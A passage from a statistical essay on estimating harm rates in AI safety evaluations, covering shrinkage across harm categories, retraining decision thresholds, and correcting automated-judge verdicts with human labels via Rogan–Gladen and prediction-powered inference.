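The estimate of the between-category variance depends heavily on H. Without H, the other seven categories have 14 harmful responses out of 280, a mean of 5%. Their squared deviations from 2 harmful responses add up to 16. Dividing by 6 and then by $40^2$ gives a variance between the direct estimates of 0.00167. Sampling noise at a shared rate of 5% would give $0.05\times0.95/40=0.00119$. The ratio of the two is 1.40, so

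$$1.40 = 1+\frac{39}{M+1}, \qquad M \approx 96.$$

The prior's weight has risen from about 13 responses to about 96.

| | Fitted to all eight | Fitted without H |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rate | 7.5% | 5% |
| Prior's weight, in responses | 13.4 | 96 |
| Weight on a category's own 40 labels | 0.75 | 0.29 |
| Estimate for G (5 of 40) | 11.2% | 7.2% |
| Estimate for H (10 of 40) | 20.6% | 10.9% |

Nothing about G's own responses has changed, yet its estimate depends on whether the evaluators happened to test H.

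One category can do this for two reasons. First, the variance uses squared deviations, and H accounts for 56 of the original total of 72. Second, the formula for $M$ divides by the ratio minus 1, a difference that falls from 2.71 to 0.40. When that difference is small, $M$ is very sensitive to small changes in the counts. If G had 4 harmful responses instead of 5, $M$ for the seven categories would be about 1,800, and their own labels would barely affect their estimates. The observed spread among the seven is also weak evidence of real differences, since seven categories with the same true rate would show at least that much spread about one time in five.

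Keeping H in the fit protects it here because H is one of only eight categories, and it would have less influence in a larger evaluation. If each of the seven ordinary counts occurred five times, giving 35 ordinary categories plus H, the fitted prior would have the weight of about 41 responses and H's estimate would fall to 15.2%. More categories make the estimate of the between-category variance more stable, but they leave a lone dangerous category with less protection.

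A full Bayesian fit deals with part of the problem. In a hospital-profiling example, Morris (2012) reports a prior for the between-hospital variance that gives intervals with adequate coverage for each hospital separately. But that coverage assumes that the hospitals' true values follow the model's distribution, and H may not follow it.

A result like H's is very unlikely under the distribution fitted to the other seven categories, which implies that only about 1 category in 1,500 would have 10 or more harmful responses out of 40. A sensible method should give the prior less weight when the labels conflict with it this much, but the beta-binomial formula gives H's labels a weight of 0.29, the same as for every other category.

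A mixture prior shrinks a category's estimate less when its count is far from what the other categories suggest. Suppose that a category's true rate has a 90% chance of coming from the seven-category distribution and a 10% chance of coming from a uniform distribution between 0 and 100%. Under the first component, the probability of exactly 10 harmful responses is 0.045%. Under the second, every count from 0 to 40 has the same probability, 1/41, or 2.4%. Seeing 10 harmful responses therefore raises the second component's probability from 10% to 86%, and H's estimate becomes 24.0%. G's estimate rises only from 7.2% to 7.6%, because a count of 5 fits the first component well.

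The evaluators have to choose the 10%, since eight categories provide little information about it. If they chose 1% instead, H's estimate would be 16.3%. The mixture also removes most of the protection against luck in the category where luck may have mattered most.

A heavy-tailed prior, such as a Student t distribution, works in much the same way, since it gives more probability to values far from the centre. Gu and Koenker favour estimating the whole shape of the prior from the data. They compared this with ordinary shrinkage, which assumes normally distributed true values, for finding the units with the highest true values while limiting false selections. The two methods did about equally well when the true values were nearly normal, but ordinary shrinkage missed considerably more of the top units when the tails were heavy. However, their other simulation used 10,000 teachers, and the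 few dozen categories in a safety evaluation provide little information about the shape of a tail.

### When understating a rate costs more

In the normal model, the posterior mean minimises expected squared error, and Efron and Morris note that it also minimises any other expected loss that depends only on the size of the error. Safety teams often care about the direction too, because overstating the rate for self-harm may lead to unnecessary retraining, while understating it may mean releasing a model that hurts people.

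Suppose that each percentage point of understatement costs $c$ times as much as a point of overstatement. Raising the estimate slightly costs 1 for every plausible true rate below it and saves $c$ for every plausible rate above it. The best estimate is where these balance, so the probability that the true rate lies below it should be

$$\frac{c}{1+c}.$$

With $c=4$, that is the 80th percentile of the posterior distribution. Under the prior fitted to all eight categories, H's estimate becomes 25.1%, almost exactly its direct estimate, and A's rises from 1.9% to 3.0%.

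Publishing these numbers as harm rates would be a mistake. They are deliberately too high, their average overstates the overall rate, and a reader who thinks $c$ should be 2 can't easily undo the adjustment. It seems better to publish an ordinary estimate with its interval and consider the consequences of errors when someone has to make a decision.

### Ranking is a different task from estimating

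Even an evaluator who accepts all four premises should not use shrunken estimates for every purpose. Shen and Louis (1998) point out in *Triple‐goal estimates in two‐stage hierarchical models* that posterior means can do poorly at ranking units or describing the spread of their true values.

The problem with the spread follows from the weight formula. Direct estimates have variance $\tau^2+v$, so multiplying their deviations from the mean by $w$ gives a variance of

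$$w^2(\tau^2+v)=w\tau^2,$$

which is less than the true $\tau^2$. In the eight-category example, the standard deviation is 8.0 percentage points for the direct estimates, 6.0 for the shrunken ones and about 6.9 for the fitted distribution of true rates. Counting the shrunken estimates above a high limit will therefore tend to give too few categories, while counting the direct estimates will tend to give too many. Paddock, Ridgeway and colleagues (2006), in *Flexible Distributions for Triple-Goal Estimates in Two-Stage Hierarchical Models*, accept that no single set of estimates can be optimal for the rates, the ranks and the distribution together. They still prefer to report one set that does well at all three, because it is easier to communicate.

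When every category has the same number of labels, ranking by shrunken estimates causes no problems in the models used here. Gu and Koenker prove for the normal case that posterior means then rank categories in the same order as their probabilities of exceeding a high cut-off. The two orders can differ when some categories have more labels than others.

This example uses two more invented categories and the prior fitted to all eight. Category J has 28 harmful responses out of 200, and K has 2 out of 10. Their shrunken estimates are 13.6% and 12.8%, but the probability that the true rate exceeds 20% is under 1% for J and about 15% for K. Someone looking for categories that might be very dangerous should look at K first, even though J has the higher expected rate.

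The cut-off used for ranking also matters. In one of Gu and Koenker's examples, ranking units by the probability that their true value was above zero found 39% of the top 5% of units, while ranking them by the probability that it was above the top-5% cut-off found 69%. The first method favoured units with strong evidence of a small effect. A safety evaluator would make the same mistake by ranking categories by how likely their harm rates are to exceed the average.

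If the order itself is what matters, Lin, Louis and colleagues (2006), in *Loss Function Based Ranking in Two-Stage, Hierarchical Models*, recommend the expected rank as a general-purpose choice. With the lowest rate ranked first, it is

$$\bar R_i=\sum_j P(p_i\ge p_j\mid \text{data}),$$

where the sum includes category $i$ itself. Lin and colleagues also warn that even the best possible ranks can be poor. Gu and Koenker give a sense of how poor. If the true values are normal and vary as much as the noise, about 53% of the units selected as the top tenth don't belong there, even when the selector knows the distribution of true values exactly. If the true values have three times the variance of the noise, which is about the ratio in the eight-category example, the share is still 36%.

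### Deciding whether a rate exceeds 10%

Many safety decisions don't require ranking the categories. If a company's policy is to retrain the model for any category with a harm rate above 10%, it needs the posterior probability that each category's rate exceeds 10%. Lin and colleagues trace this approach to a 1997 proposal by Normand and others for comparing medical providers.

Call this probability $q$, and let a needless retraining cost $\lambda$ times as much as missing a category above the limit. Retraining has an expected cost of $\lambda(1-q)$, and doing nothing has an expected cost of $q$. The company should therefore retrain when

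$$q \ge \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda},$$

which is also the rule that Gu and Koenker derive. If a miss is four times as costly as a needless retraining, $\lambda$ is 0.25 and the company should act when $q$ is at least 20%. With the prior fitted to all eight categories, the probabilities are as follows.

| Category | Harmful out of 40 | Shrunken estimate | Probability that the rate exceeds 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
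| A | 0 | 1.9% | 0.4% |
| B, C | 1 | 3.8% | 3% |
| D, E | 2 | 5.6% | 9% |
| F | 3 | 7.5% | 22% |
| G | 5 | 11.2% | 57% |
| H | 10 | 20.6% | 99% |

The company should retrain for F, G and H. F's expected rate is well below the 10% limit, so comparing the shrunken estimates with the limit would have missed it, but its probability of exceeding the limit is just high enough to justify retraining. If the two errors were equally bad, the probability cut-off would be 50% and only G and H would qualify. The probabilities add up to 2.0, the expected number of categories above the limit.

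Like the estimates, these probabilities depend on the prior. If the evaluators fit the prior without H, the probability for H is 61%, so the company would still act, but the probability for G drops from 57% to 11%, which reverses the decision. More labels would be most useful for G, because its own 40 are too few to settle the decision, and what the other categories imply about G depends on which of them the evaluators include.

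## Correcting an automated judge with human labels

More labels in category G would help the company decide, but people may not have time to provide them. An automated judge could mark thousands of G's responses instead. The judge makes errors, so the share it flags can differ from G's harm rate, and evaluators also need a sample labelled by people to measure those errors and correct for them. They can estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity, or only its average error. Both methods correct the rate for one category, or one overall rate, at a time.

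In an invented example, a judge labels 1,000 responses from one category and flags 100 of them, a flag rate of 10%. The evaluators then draw another 40 responses at random from the same population, and both the judge and people label them.

| | Harmful (human label) | Harmless (human label) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Judge does not flag | 1 | 34 | 35 |
| Total | 3 | 37 | 40 |

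The human labels alone give a harm rate of 3/40, or 7.5%, with a standard error of 4.2 percentage points. Combining them with the judge's labels helps only if the corrected estimate has a smaller standard error.

### Inverting the flag rate

For a harm rate $p$, the flag rate $f$ is the sum of the harmful responses that the judge catches, $\text{sensitivity}\times p$, and its false alarms, $(1-\text{specificity})\times(1-p)$. Collecting the terms in $p$ turns this earlier formula into a straight line:

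$$f = (1-\text{specificity}) + J\,p, \qquad J = \text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1.$$

The line starts at the false-alarm rate and rises with slope $J$, which statisticians call Youden's index. A perfect judge has $J=1$. A judge that flags harmful and harmless responses equally often has $J=0$, and its flag rate then contains no information about the harm rate. For any other judge, solving for $p$ gives

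$$\hat p = \frac{f+\text{specificity}-1}{J}.$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. The earlier invented judge had 80% sensitivity, 94% specificity and a flag rate of 9.7%, so the correction gives $(0.097-0.06)/0.74 = 5\%$, which is the true rate.

But that calculation used the judge's true sensitivity and specificity, and evaluators have only estimates. In the 40-label case, the estimated sensitivity is 2/3 and the estimated specificity is 34/37, or 91.9%. The corrected harm rate is $(0.100-0.081)/0.586$, or 3.2%. If the judge had raised one more false alarm among the 37 harmless responses, the estimated false-alarm rate would have been 10.8%, higher than the 10.0% flag rate, and the corrected harm rate would have been −1.5%.

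When harm is rare, an error in the judge's specificity changes the corrected estimate much more than an equal error in its sensitivity. The estimate shifts by about $(1-p)/J$ times a small error in specificity, but only $p/J$ times a small error in sensitivity. At a true rate of 5%, these factors are 1.3 and 0.07 for the judge with 94% specificity.

### The interval for a corrected rate

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the corrected rate as approximately

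$$\frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{f(1-f)}{n}+(1-p)^2\,\frac{\text{spec}(1-\text{spec})}{m_0}+p^2\,\frac{\text{sens}(1-\text{sens})}{m_1}\right],$$

where $n$ is the number of responses that only the judge has marked, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of harmless and harmful responses in the labelled sample. In the 40-label case, the three terms in the brackets are 0.00009, 0.00189 and 0.00008. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the specificity, and dividing by $J^2$ almost triples it. The standard error is 7.7 points, nearly twice that of the human labels alone.

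To compute the interval, Lee and colleagues add a few imaginary responses to each group before applying the formula, which helps when counts are small. They also shift the centre slightly, then cut off anything below 0% or above 100%. In the 40-label case, the interval runs from 0% to about 17%. In their simulations, which used 1,000 judged responses and 200 labels, the intervals contained the true rate close to 95% of the time, whatever that rate was. Intervals computed from the raw verdicts almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values where the judge's errors happened to cancel out.

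Lee and colleagues also recommend a way to divide the labels. Evaluators first label a small pilot set, for example 10 harmful and 10 harmless responses, and then aim for

$$\frac{m_0}{m_1}\approx\left(\frac1f-1\right)\sqrt{\frac{1-\text{spec}}{1-\text{sens}}}.$$

For the judge with 80% sensitivity, 94% specificity and a flag rate of 9.7%, the rule gives about five harmless responses for each harmful one, or 167 harmless and 33 harmful out of 200. The rule uses the flag rate in place of the harm rate, which is a poor approximation when harm is rare. Minimising the variance formula directly gives a ratio of about 11 to 1.

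Evaluators also can't tell which responses are harmful until people label them. At a harm rate of 5%, finding 33 harmful responses would take about 660 labels. A random sample of 200 would contain about 10 harmful responses and 190 harmless ones. With a very large judged pool, the estimate from that sample would have a standard error of 2.4 points, as good as the recommended split, compared with 3.1 points for an even split. So for rare harms, evaluators lose almost no precision by labelling at random.

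### Subtracting the judge's average error

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, doesn't need the sensitivity or the specificity. Count a harmful human label or a flag as 1 and anything else as 0. The judge's error on a response is its verdict minus the human label, so a false alarm is +1, a miss is −1 and a correct verdict is 0. Over any population,

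$$\text{harm rate}=\text{flag rate}-\text{average error}.$$

The evaluators estimate the flag rate from the 1,000 judged responses and the judge's average error from the 40 labelled ones. On those 40, the judge raised three false alarms and missed one harmful response, so its average error is $(3-1)/40$, or 5%. The PPI estimate is the flag rate minus this error, $10\%-5\%=5.0\%$. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that this estimate is unbiased at any sample size if the labelled sample is random, however bad the judge is.

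The two parts come from separate samples, so their variances add:

$$\frac{f(1-f)}{n}+\frac{\text{variance of the errors}}{m}.$$

Here $m$ is the number of labelled responses. The first term is $0.09/1{,}000$ and the second is $0.0975/40$, which gives a standard error of 5.0 points. The human labels alone gave 4.2 points, so using the judge made the estimate less precise. The judge made four mistakes in 40 responses, and only three of the responses were harmful, so its average error was harder to estimate than the harm rate.

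### Choosing how much of the judge to use

Starting from the human labels, the plain PPI estimate can be written as $\bar y+(f-f_{\text{lab}})$, where $\bar y$ is the share of the labelled sample that people called harmful and $f_{\text{lab}}$ is the judge's flag rate on that sample. In the 40-label case, the judge flagged 12.5% of the labelled sample but only 10% of the larger one. The labelled sample therefore probably has a higher share of harmful responses than the larger one, and the estimate should be a little lower than $\bar y$. Plain PPI lowers it by the full 2.5 points, as if every extra flag were an extra harmful response.

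The tuned version, PPI++, multiplies the adjustment by a slope $\lambda$:

$$\hat p_\lambda=\bar y+\lambda\,(f-f_{\text{lab}}).$$

A slope of 0 ignores the judge and a slope of 1 gives plain PPI. For any slope fixed in advance, the estimate is unbiased, because $f$ and $f_{\text{lab}}$ have the same expected value. The slope only affects the variance. Writing $y$ for the human label and $g$ for the judge's verdict, the variance is

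$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(y)}{m}-\frac{2\lambda\operatorname{Cov}(y,g)}{m}+\lambda^2\operatorname{Var}(g)\left(\frac1n+\frac1m\right).$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $\lambda$ to zero gives the best slope,

$$\lambda^*=\frac{n}{n+m}\times\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(y,g)}{\operatorname{Var}(g)}.$$

For yes-or-no labels, the second factor is the share of flagged responses that are harmful minus the share of unflagged responses that are harmful. In the 40-label case, that is $2/5-1/35$, or 0.37, and the best slope is 0.36. With that slope, the adjustment shrinks from 2.5 points to 0.9, the estimate is 6.6%, and the standard error falls to 3.7 points.

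| Method | Estimated harm rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 7.5% | 4.2 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 3.2% | 7.7 points |
| Plain PPI | 5.0% | 5.0 points |
| Tuned PPI | 6.6% | 3.7 points |

The formula for the best slope also explains why plain PPI did so badly. When the judge has marked far more responses than people have labelled, plain PPI beats using the human labels alone only if the difference between the two shares exceeds one half. Few judges will meet this condition when harm is rare, because most of their flags are false alarms. At a harm rate of 5%, the difference is only 0.40 even for the judge with 80% sensitivity and 94% specificity.

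A more direct calculation gives the same 6.6%. In the labelled sample, 40% of flagged responses and 2.9% of unflagged ones were harmful. The judge flagged 105 of all 1,040 responses. Averaging the two harm rates, weighted by the shares of flagged and unflagged responses, gives $0.40\times0.101+0.029\times0.899$. Chen and colleagues prove that, for yes-or-no labels, this estimate and well-tuned PPI have the same large-sample variance. No standard estimator can have a lower one without further assumptions.

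### When a judge is worth using

Chen and colleagues also prove that plain PPI has a lower large-sample variance than Rogan–Gladen for every imperfect judge that does better than chance, provided the labels come from the population being measured. In their simulations, with 2,000 responses and between 20 and 200 labels, tuned PPI usually gave intervals 35% to 55% narrower than plain PPI. With a judge of 60% sensitivity and 60% specificity, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from tuned PPI.

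Those simulations used true rates from 10% to 90%, but harm rates are often lower. The variance formulas still apply at lower rates in large samples. The table uses the earlier judge with 80% sensitivity and 94% specificity, and assumes a random labelled sample and a much larger judged pool. It shows how many labels without a judge would be as informative as one label with it.

| True harm rate | Rogan–Gladen | Plain PPI | Tuned PPI |
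|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.09 | 0.17 | 1.09 |
| 5% | 0.42 | 0.73 | 1.42 |
| 25% | 1.25 | 1.97 | 2.25 |

At a 25% harm rate, all three methods improve on using the human labels alone. At 1%, plain PPI loses five-sixths of the labels' value, and tuned PPI improves on the labels alone by only 9%. The judge is equally accurate in each row, but its false alarms matter more as harm gets rarer.

Lee and colleagues derive the condition under which Rogan–Gladen beats human labels alone. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least 85% when the true rate is 50%. By the same formula, they must be about 96% at a true rate of 5% and about 99% at 1%.

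Tuned PPI has no such threshold in large samples, because a useless judge gets a slope of zero. Its benefit depends on $\rho^2$, the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels:

$$\text{value of one label}=\frac{1}{1-\rho^2\,\frac{n}{n+m}}, \qquad \rho^2=\frac{J^2\,p(1-p)}{f(1-f)}.$$

In the 40-label case, $\rho^2$ is 0.22, so adding a thousand verdicts from the judge makes the 40 human labels as informative as about 51. Arawjo suggests using a judge only if $\rho^2$ is at least 0.4, where the simulated gain was about 1.5 times, and considers a judge below 0.2 too poor to use. By this rule, the judge in the table is too poor at a harm rate of 1% ($\rho^2=0.09$), borderline at 5% (0.30) and worthwhile at 25% (0.56).

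Reducing false alarms is therefore the best first step in improving a judge for rare harms. At a harm rate of 5%, raising specificity from 94% to 99% would increase the value of each label with tuned PPI from 1.4 to 2.7 labels used without the judge. Raising sensitivity from 80% to 100% would only increase it to 1.8.

Real judges have often fallen short. Chen and colleagues tested two judges on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two model responses. They estimated how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three rivals. Their labelled sample was 10% of the votes, or 41 to 49 votes per pair. The 90% intervals were 0.27 to 0.30 wide with tuned PPI, 0.35 to 0.44 with plain PPI and 0.76 to 0.96 with Rogan–Gladen.

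Tuned PPI clearly did better than the other corrections, but the usual formula for 41 to 49 human votes alone, at a win rate near 50%, gives an interval about 0.23 to 0.26 wide. The judges, which were weak, with $J$ between 0.14 and 0.46, don't seem to have added any precision. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena data and found that none was good enough for Rogan–Gladen to do better than human labels alone, although GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

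These judges predicted which response people would prefer, and that may be harder than applying a written harm policy. Still, evaluators should estimate $\rho^2$ for their own task before assuming that a judge will save labels.

### Reusing old labels

Rogan–Gladen's labelled sample doesn't need to have the same harm rate as the new data, an advantage that the variance comparison leaves out. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works on the new data if the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both.

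Suppose that evaluators label a sample from a red-team test, where 30% of responses are harmful, and then use the judge with 80% sensitivity and 94% specificity on a new population with a harm rate of 5%. Rogan–Gladen still gives 5%. PPI gives 11.5%, because the judge's average error has changed from −1.8 points in the red-team sample, where misses outnumber false alarms, to +4.7 points in the new population, where false alarms are more common. Tuning the slope does not solve this, because the share of flagged responses that are harmful has changed too.

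Lee and colleagues acknowledge that it is a strong assumption that a judge's sensitivity and specificity are stable. The length or style of a response, or the type of prompt, may affect the judge's verdicts. Its error rates may also differ between categories, which matters when evaluators pool labels from several categories.

A small change in the judge's specificity can cause a large error in the corrected harm rate. If the judge flags a new model's harmless responses slightly more often, so that its specificity is 90% rather than 94%, a true harm rate of 5% produces a flag rate of 13.5%. Correcting that with the old specificity gives $(0.135-0.06)/0.74$, or 10.1%, twice the true rate. The 4-point error in specificity becomes an error of about 5 points in the estimated harm rate, roughly 1.3 times as large.

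Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that using the same sensitivity and specificity to correct a judge's scores for two models can reverse their ranking. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. But the judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at grading Gemma's answers, with a $J$ of 0.09 compared with 0.38 for Qwen's. The shared correction made Gemma look 33 points less accurate than Qwen (95% interval 19 to 49 points less). Fiedler shows that any method that shares these estimates between models multiplies the mismatch by $1/J$.

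Giving each model its own labelled sample removed the false confidence, but the Rogan–Gladen interval, from −63 to +53 points, was too wide to be useful. Tuned PPI with separate labels correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at 14.9 points, and the interval of 5.9 to 23.7 points excluded the true value.

Fiedler recommends reporting $J$ for each model and checking whether the difference could plausibly be zero. That check is necessary, but it doesn't make sharing a correction safe. On the maths questions, the difference in $J$ passed this check. The true gap between the two models was 0.3 points, but the shared correction gave a gap of 8.9 points in the wrong direction, with an interval that excluded zero. Evaluators make the same kind of comparison when they test whether a new model is safer than the old one, and the rates are often close, so it's worth paying for fresh labels.

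### Very small labelled samples

Tuned PPI is guaranteed to be no worse than human labels alone only in large samples, where the best slope can be estimated accurately. With 40 labels, the estimated slope can depend on one or two responses. In the invented case, it is 0.37 before the small correction for sample size. It would have been 0.17 if people had called one of the two harmful flagged responses harmless, and 0.57 if they had called one of the three false alarms harmful. The standard error of 3.7 points is somewhat too small because it is calculated as if the slope were known.

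Arawjo's software, evalstats, deals with this by shrinking the estimated slope towards a target, also estimated from the labels, and by accounting for the slope's uncertainty. It does not report results when there are fewer than 15 human labels. Arawjo chose this cutoff partly from simulations and partly because Eyre and Madras had found that PPI can do worse than human labels alone when labels are very scarce. In 2,046 simulated scenarios per test where there was no real difference, the corrected tests produced false positives at close to the intended rate.

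Fifteen labels are too few for rare harms, though. At a harm rate of 5%, a random sample of 15 responses contains no harmful ones 46% of the time. When that happens, the estimated slope is zero, so tuned PPI returns an estimate of 0% with a standard error of zero. Rogan–Gladen can't be calculated, because estimating sensitivity requires harmful responses. Even a sample of 40 contains no harmful responses 13% of the time.

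The normal 95% interval around the tuned estimate of 6.6% would run from −0.7% to 13.9%, but a harm rate can't be negative. Chen and colleagues instead calculate the interval on the logit scale and convert it back, which gives 2.1% to 18.6%. The Wilson interval for the human labels alone is 2.6% to 19.9%, so the judge makes little practical difference.

Another approach is to limit how bad or how good the judge could be. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) choose the harm rate, sensitivity and false-alarm rate that make the observed labels and verdicts most probable, while keeping the judge's two rates within set limits. By default, the limits are 75% Bayesian intervals computed from the labelled sample. In the 40-label case, the sensitivity would have to lie between about 35% and 84%, and the false-alarm rate between about 5% and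 16%. The best fit without limits has a sensitivity of 61% and a false-alarm rate of 6.5%, both within those ranges, so the estimated harm rate remains 6.6%.

The limits make a difference only in samples where the unrestricted fit is less plausible. Shen and colleagues tested the method on real data, including a test that estimated how often a small model, Alpaca-7B, gave unsafe responses. They found that it reduced mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with tuned PPI and similar methods. A version that fits separate error rates for different levels of judge confidence reduced it by up to about 30%.

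Wrong limits introduce a bias that more data won't remove. When harm is rare, most of this bias comes from the limits on the false-alarm rate. At a harm rate of 5%, a small mistake in the false-alarm rate causes 19 times as much bias as an equal mistake in the sensitivity. The mathematical results also assume fixed values for the judge's error rates, but in practice the limits come from the same labels as the estimate. The 9% gain is small, so tuned PPI, which needs no limits, seems the better default.

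### Why the labels need a probability sample

These corrections all need labels that represent the responses being measured, or at least the judge's errors on them. A probability sample, in which every response has a known, nonzero chance of selection, ensures this. But reviewers often choose responses for other reasons, such as a user complaint or a flag from the judge.

The table shows what evaluators would find if harmful responses, or flagged responses, were twice as likely as the others to enter the labelled sample and nobody adjusted for it. In this example, the judge again has 80% sensitivity and 94% specificity, and the true harm rate is 5%. The evaluators have so many labels that sampling error disappears, and an even larger judged pool.

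| Method | Random labels | Harmful responses twice as likely | Flagged responses twice as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 5.0% | 9.5% | 8.2% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 5.0% | 5.0% | −2.1% |
| Plain PPI | 5.0% | 6.2% | 0.2% |
| Tuned PPI | 5.0% | 7.6% | 5.0% |

Rogan–Gladen gives the right answer if responses are selected for human labeling based only on whether they are harmful, because the judge's sensitivity and specificity don't change. If selection depends only on the judge's flag, the share of flagged responses that are harmful doesn't change, so tuned PPI gives the right answer. In practice, selection may depend on both, and on other things such as a user's complaint.

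Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, simulated such a bias with real ratings. They used PRISM, a dataset of conversations in which people rated every model response from 1 to 100, so the true averages were known. They repeatedly drew samples in which responses that users had rejected were about twice as likely to be included, and analysed each sample as if it were random. The bias looks slight when measured by the correlation between a response's rating and whether it was in the sample, which had an absolute value of only 0.029 with 5% of the responses labelled.

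The average rating stayed biased as the samples grew. Larger samples narrowed the intervals around the wrong value, so the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value far less than 95% of the time. PPI did not fix this, because the biased sample also misrepresented the average error of the predictions.

Kawano and colleagues point out that evaluators can't tell from the labels alone how responses were selected or whether a correction for the selection has worked. Evaluators may still make some responses more likely to be labelled than others if they set the probabilities themselves. They then weight each labelled response by 1 divided by its chance of selection, so a response with twice the usual chance counts half as much. They can't do this for labels that reviewers collected from complaints, because nobody knows the probabilities. Those labels may help evaluators find new kinds of failure,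 but estimating the harm rate requires a separate probability sample.

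## Whether judges are equally reliable in every category

A judge may make more mistakes in some categories than in others, so a correction estimated from fraud responses could give the wrong harm rate for self-harm. Several teams have tested how reliable judges are in different categories, but they don't all define "reliable" the same way.

### Three meanings of reliability

A judge may be called reliable because it agrees with human labels, because it agrees with other judges, or because it gives the same verdict when it sees a response again, perhaps translated or reworded. Only agreement with human labels measures error. If two judges flagged every response containing a swear word and nothing else, they would always agree with each other and give the same verdict each time they saw a response, but both would miss a guide to defrauding pensioners that contained no swear words.

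When two judges give different verdicts on a response, one of them must be wrong, so their error rates add up to at least the share of responses on which they disagree. A judge that gives different verdicts on two versions of a response with the same meaning must also be wrong about one of them.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, measured self-consistency and agreement with people separately. They asked 11 language models which of two responses was safer, using 2,303 pairs from five areas of harm, each labelled by three people. Most of the judges gave nearly identical results on repeated runs. They then showed the judges two copies of the same response, one with an apology added at the start. Claude 3 Haiku, one of the consistent judges, wrongly favored the apologetic copy by 67 percentage points, even though an apology doesn't make the rest of a response safer.

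### The same judge scores differently when harm is rare

Some of these studies report Cohen's kappa, which corrects the agreement between two sets of verdicts for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of responses on which the two agree. The chance level $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each kept its own flag rate but assigned its flags at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the chance level. Krippendorff's alpha is similar and can handle more than two judges.

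Kappa and precision (the share of flagged responses that are harmful) both depend on the harm rate as well as on the judge. Every row of the table uses the hypothetical judge from earlier, with 80% sensitivity and 94% specificity.

| Harm rate | Agreement with human labels | Kappa | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 93.9% | 0.19 | 12% |
| 5% | 93.3% | 0.51 | 41% |
| 25% | 90.5% | 0.74 | 82% |
| 50% | 87.0% | 0.74 | 93% |

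This judge looks poor in the first category and good in the last by both kappa and precision, but raw agreement ranks the categories in the opposite order. Precision is low when harm is rare because most flags are false alarms. Kappa is low because chance agreement at a 1% harm rate is already 92.4%, so even a good judge has little room to improve on it. Raw agreement is high because most responses are harmless, and this judge errs less often on those.

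Kappa stops being useful when nearly all labels are the same. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) therefore reports raw agreement instead. Two people checked 80 responses, almost all of them harmful, and agreed on 75.

Sensitivity and specificity don't have this problem, because sensitivity is calculated only from harmful responses and specificity only from harmless ones. They are the right measures for comparing categories, but few studies report them for each category.

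### Where judges disagree with one another

Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, tested whether judges agreed with each other and whether each was consistent with itself, without using human labels. GPT-4o mini answered 300 prompts that asked for advice in regulated fields such as finance or for automated decisions about people, and 56 prompts about violence, self-harm, crime and similar subjects. Six language models then judged whether each response was safe.

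In English, pairs of judges agreed on average on 74% of the responses in the advice and decision group (alpha −0.04) and 92% of those in the violence group (alpha 0.60). When two judges disagree, at least one is wrong, so the six judges' average error rate must be at least half the average disagreement rate, or 13% for the first group and 4% for the second. These are only lower limits, so they don't prove that the judges made more errors on advice.

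Much of the disagreement on advice seems to come from one strict judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, which marked most of these responses unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice. One judge like this can bring alpha down to zero even if no judge makes random errors. If five judges marked every response safe and a sixth marked every one unsafe, 67% of pairs of verdicts would agree and alpha would be −0.2. A written policy on when such advice is acceptable might settle many of these disagreements.

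GPT-4o mini mostly refused the violence prompts or gave standard disclaimers, but it almost never refused the advice prompts. Refusals are easy to recognise, so the judges may have agreed more on the violence group because its responses were easier to judge, rather than because of their subject.

To test self-consistency, the team translated the prompts and responses into five other languages and compared each judge's verdicts across all six. Alpha was lower on advice than on violence for all five judges that had a value for both, but by raw agreement, four of the six judges were more consistent on advice. GPT-4o mini, which was also one of the judges, called every advice response safe in every language, so its raw agreement was 100%, but its alpha was undefined because its verdicts never varied. I would put more weight on the disagreement between judges, where both measures support the same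 conclusion.

*RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) compared three safety classifiers on responses in 20 categories. Five models answered up to 20 harmful questions per category under four conditions, which differed in whether the model received documents and what those documents contained. The table below shows flag rates for categories with 400 responses each.

| Category | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma | WildGuard |
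|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 8.2% | 26.0% | 23.0% |
| Cyberattacks | 24.0% | 4.2% | 22.2% |
| Fraud | 14.8% | 0.2% | 16.2% |
| Chemical weapons | 15.8% | 33.0% | 19.0% |
| All 20 categories | 14.1% | 16.9% | 19.6% |

The judges' overall flag rates look similar, but their rates within categories are very different. The study has no human labels for harm, so it can't establish any judge's error rates, but it can still show that they differ between categories. If two judges are better than chance and each has the same sensitivity and specificity in every category, both flag rates must rise or fall with the harm rate. From assault to cyberattacks, Llama Guard's flag rate nearly tripled while ShieldGemma's fell by more than four-fifths. At least one of them must therefore have different error rates in the two categories, unless the difference is due to chance, which seems unlikely with gaps this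 large.

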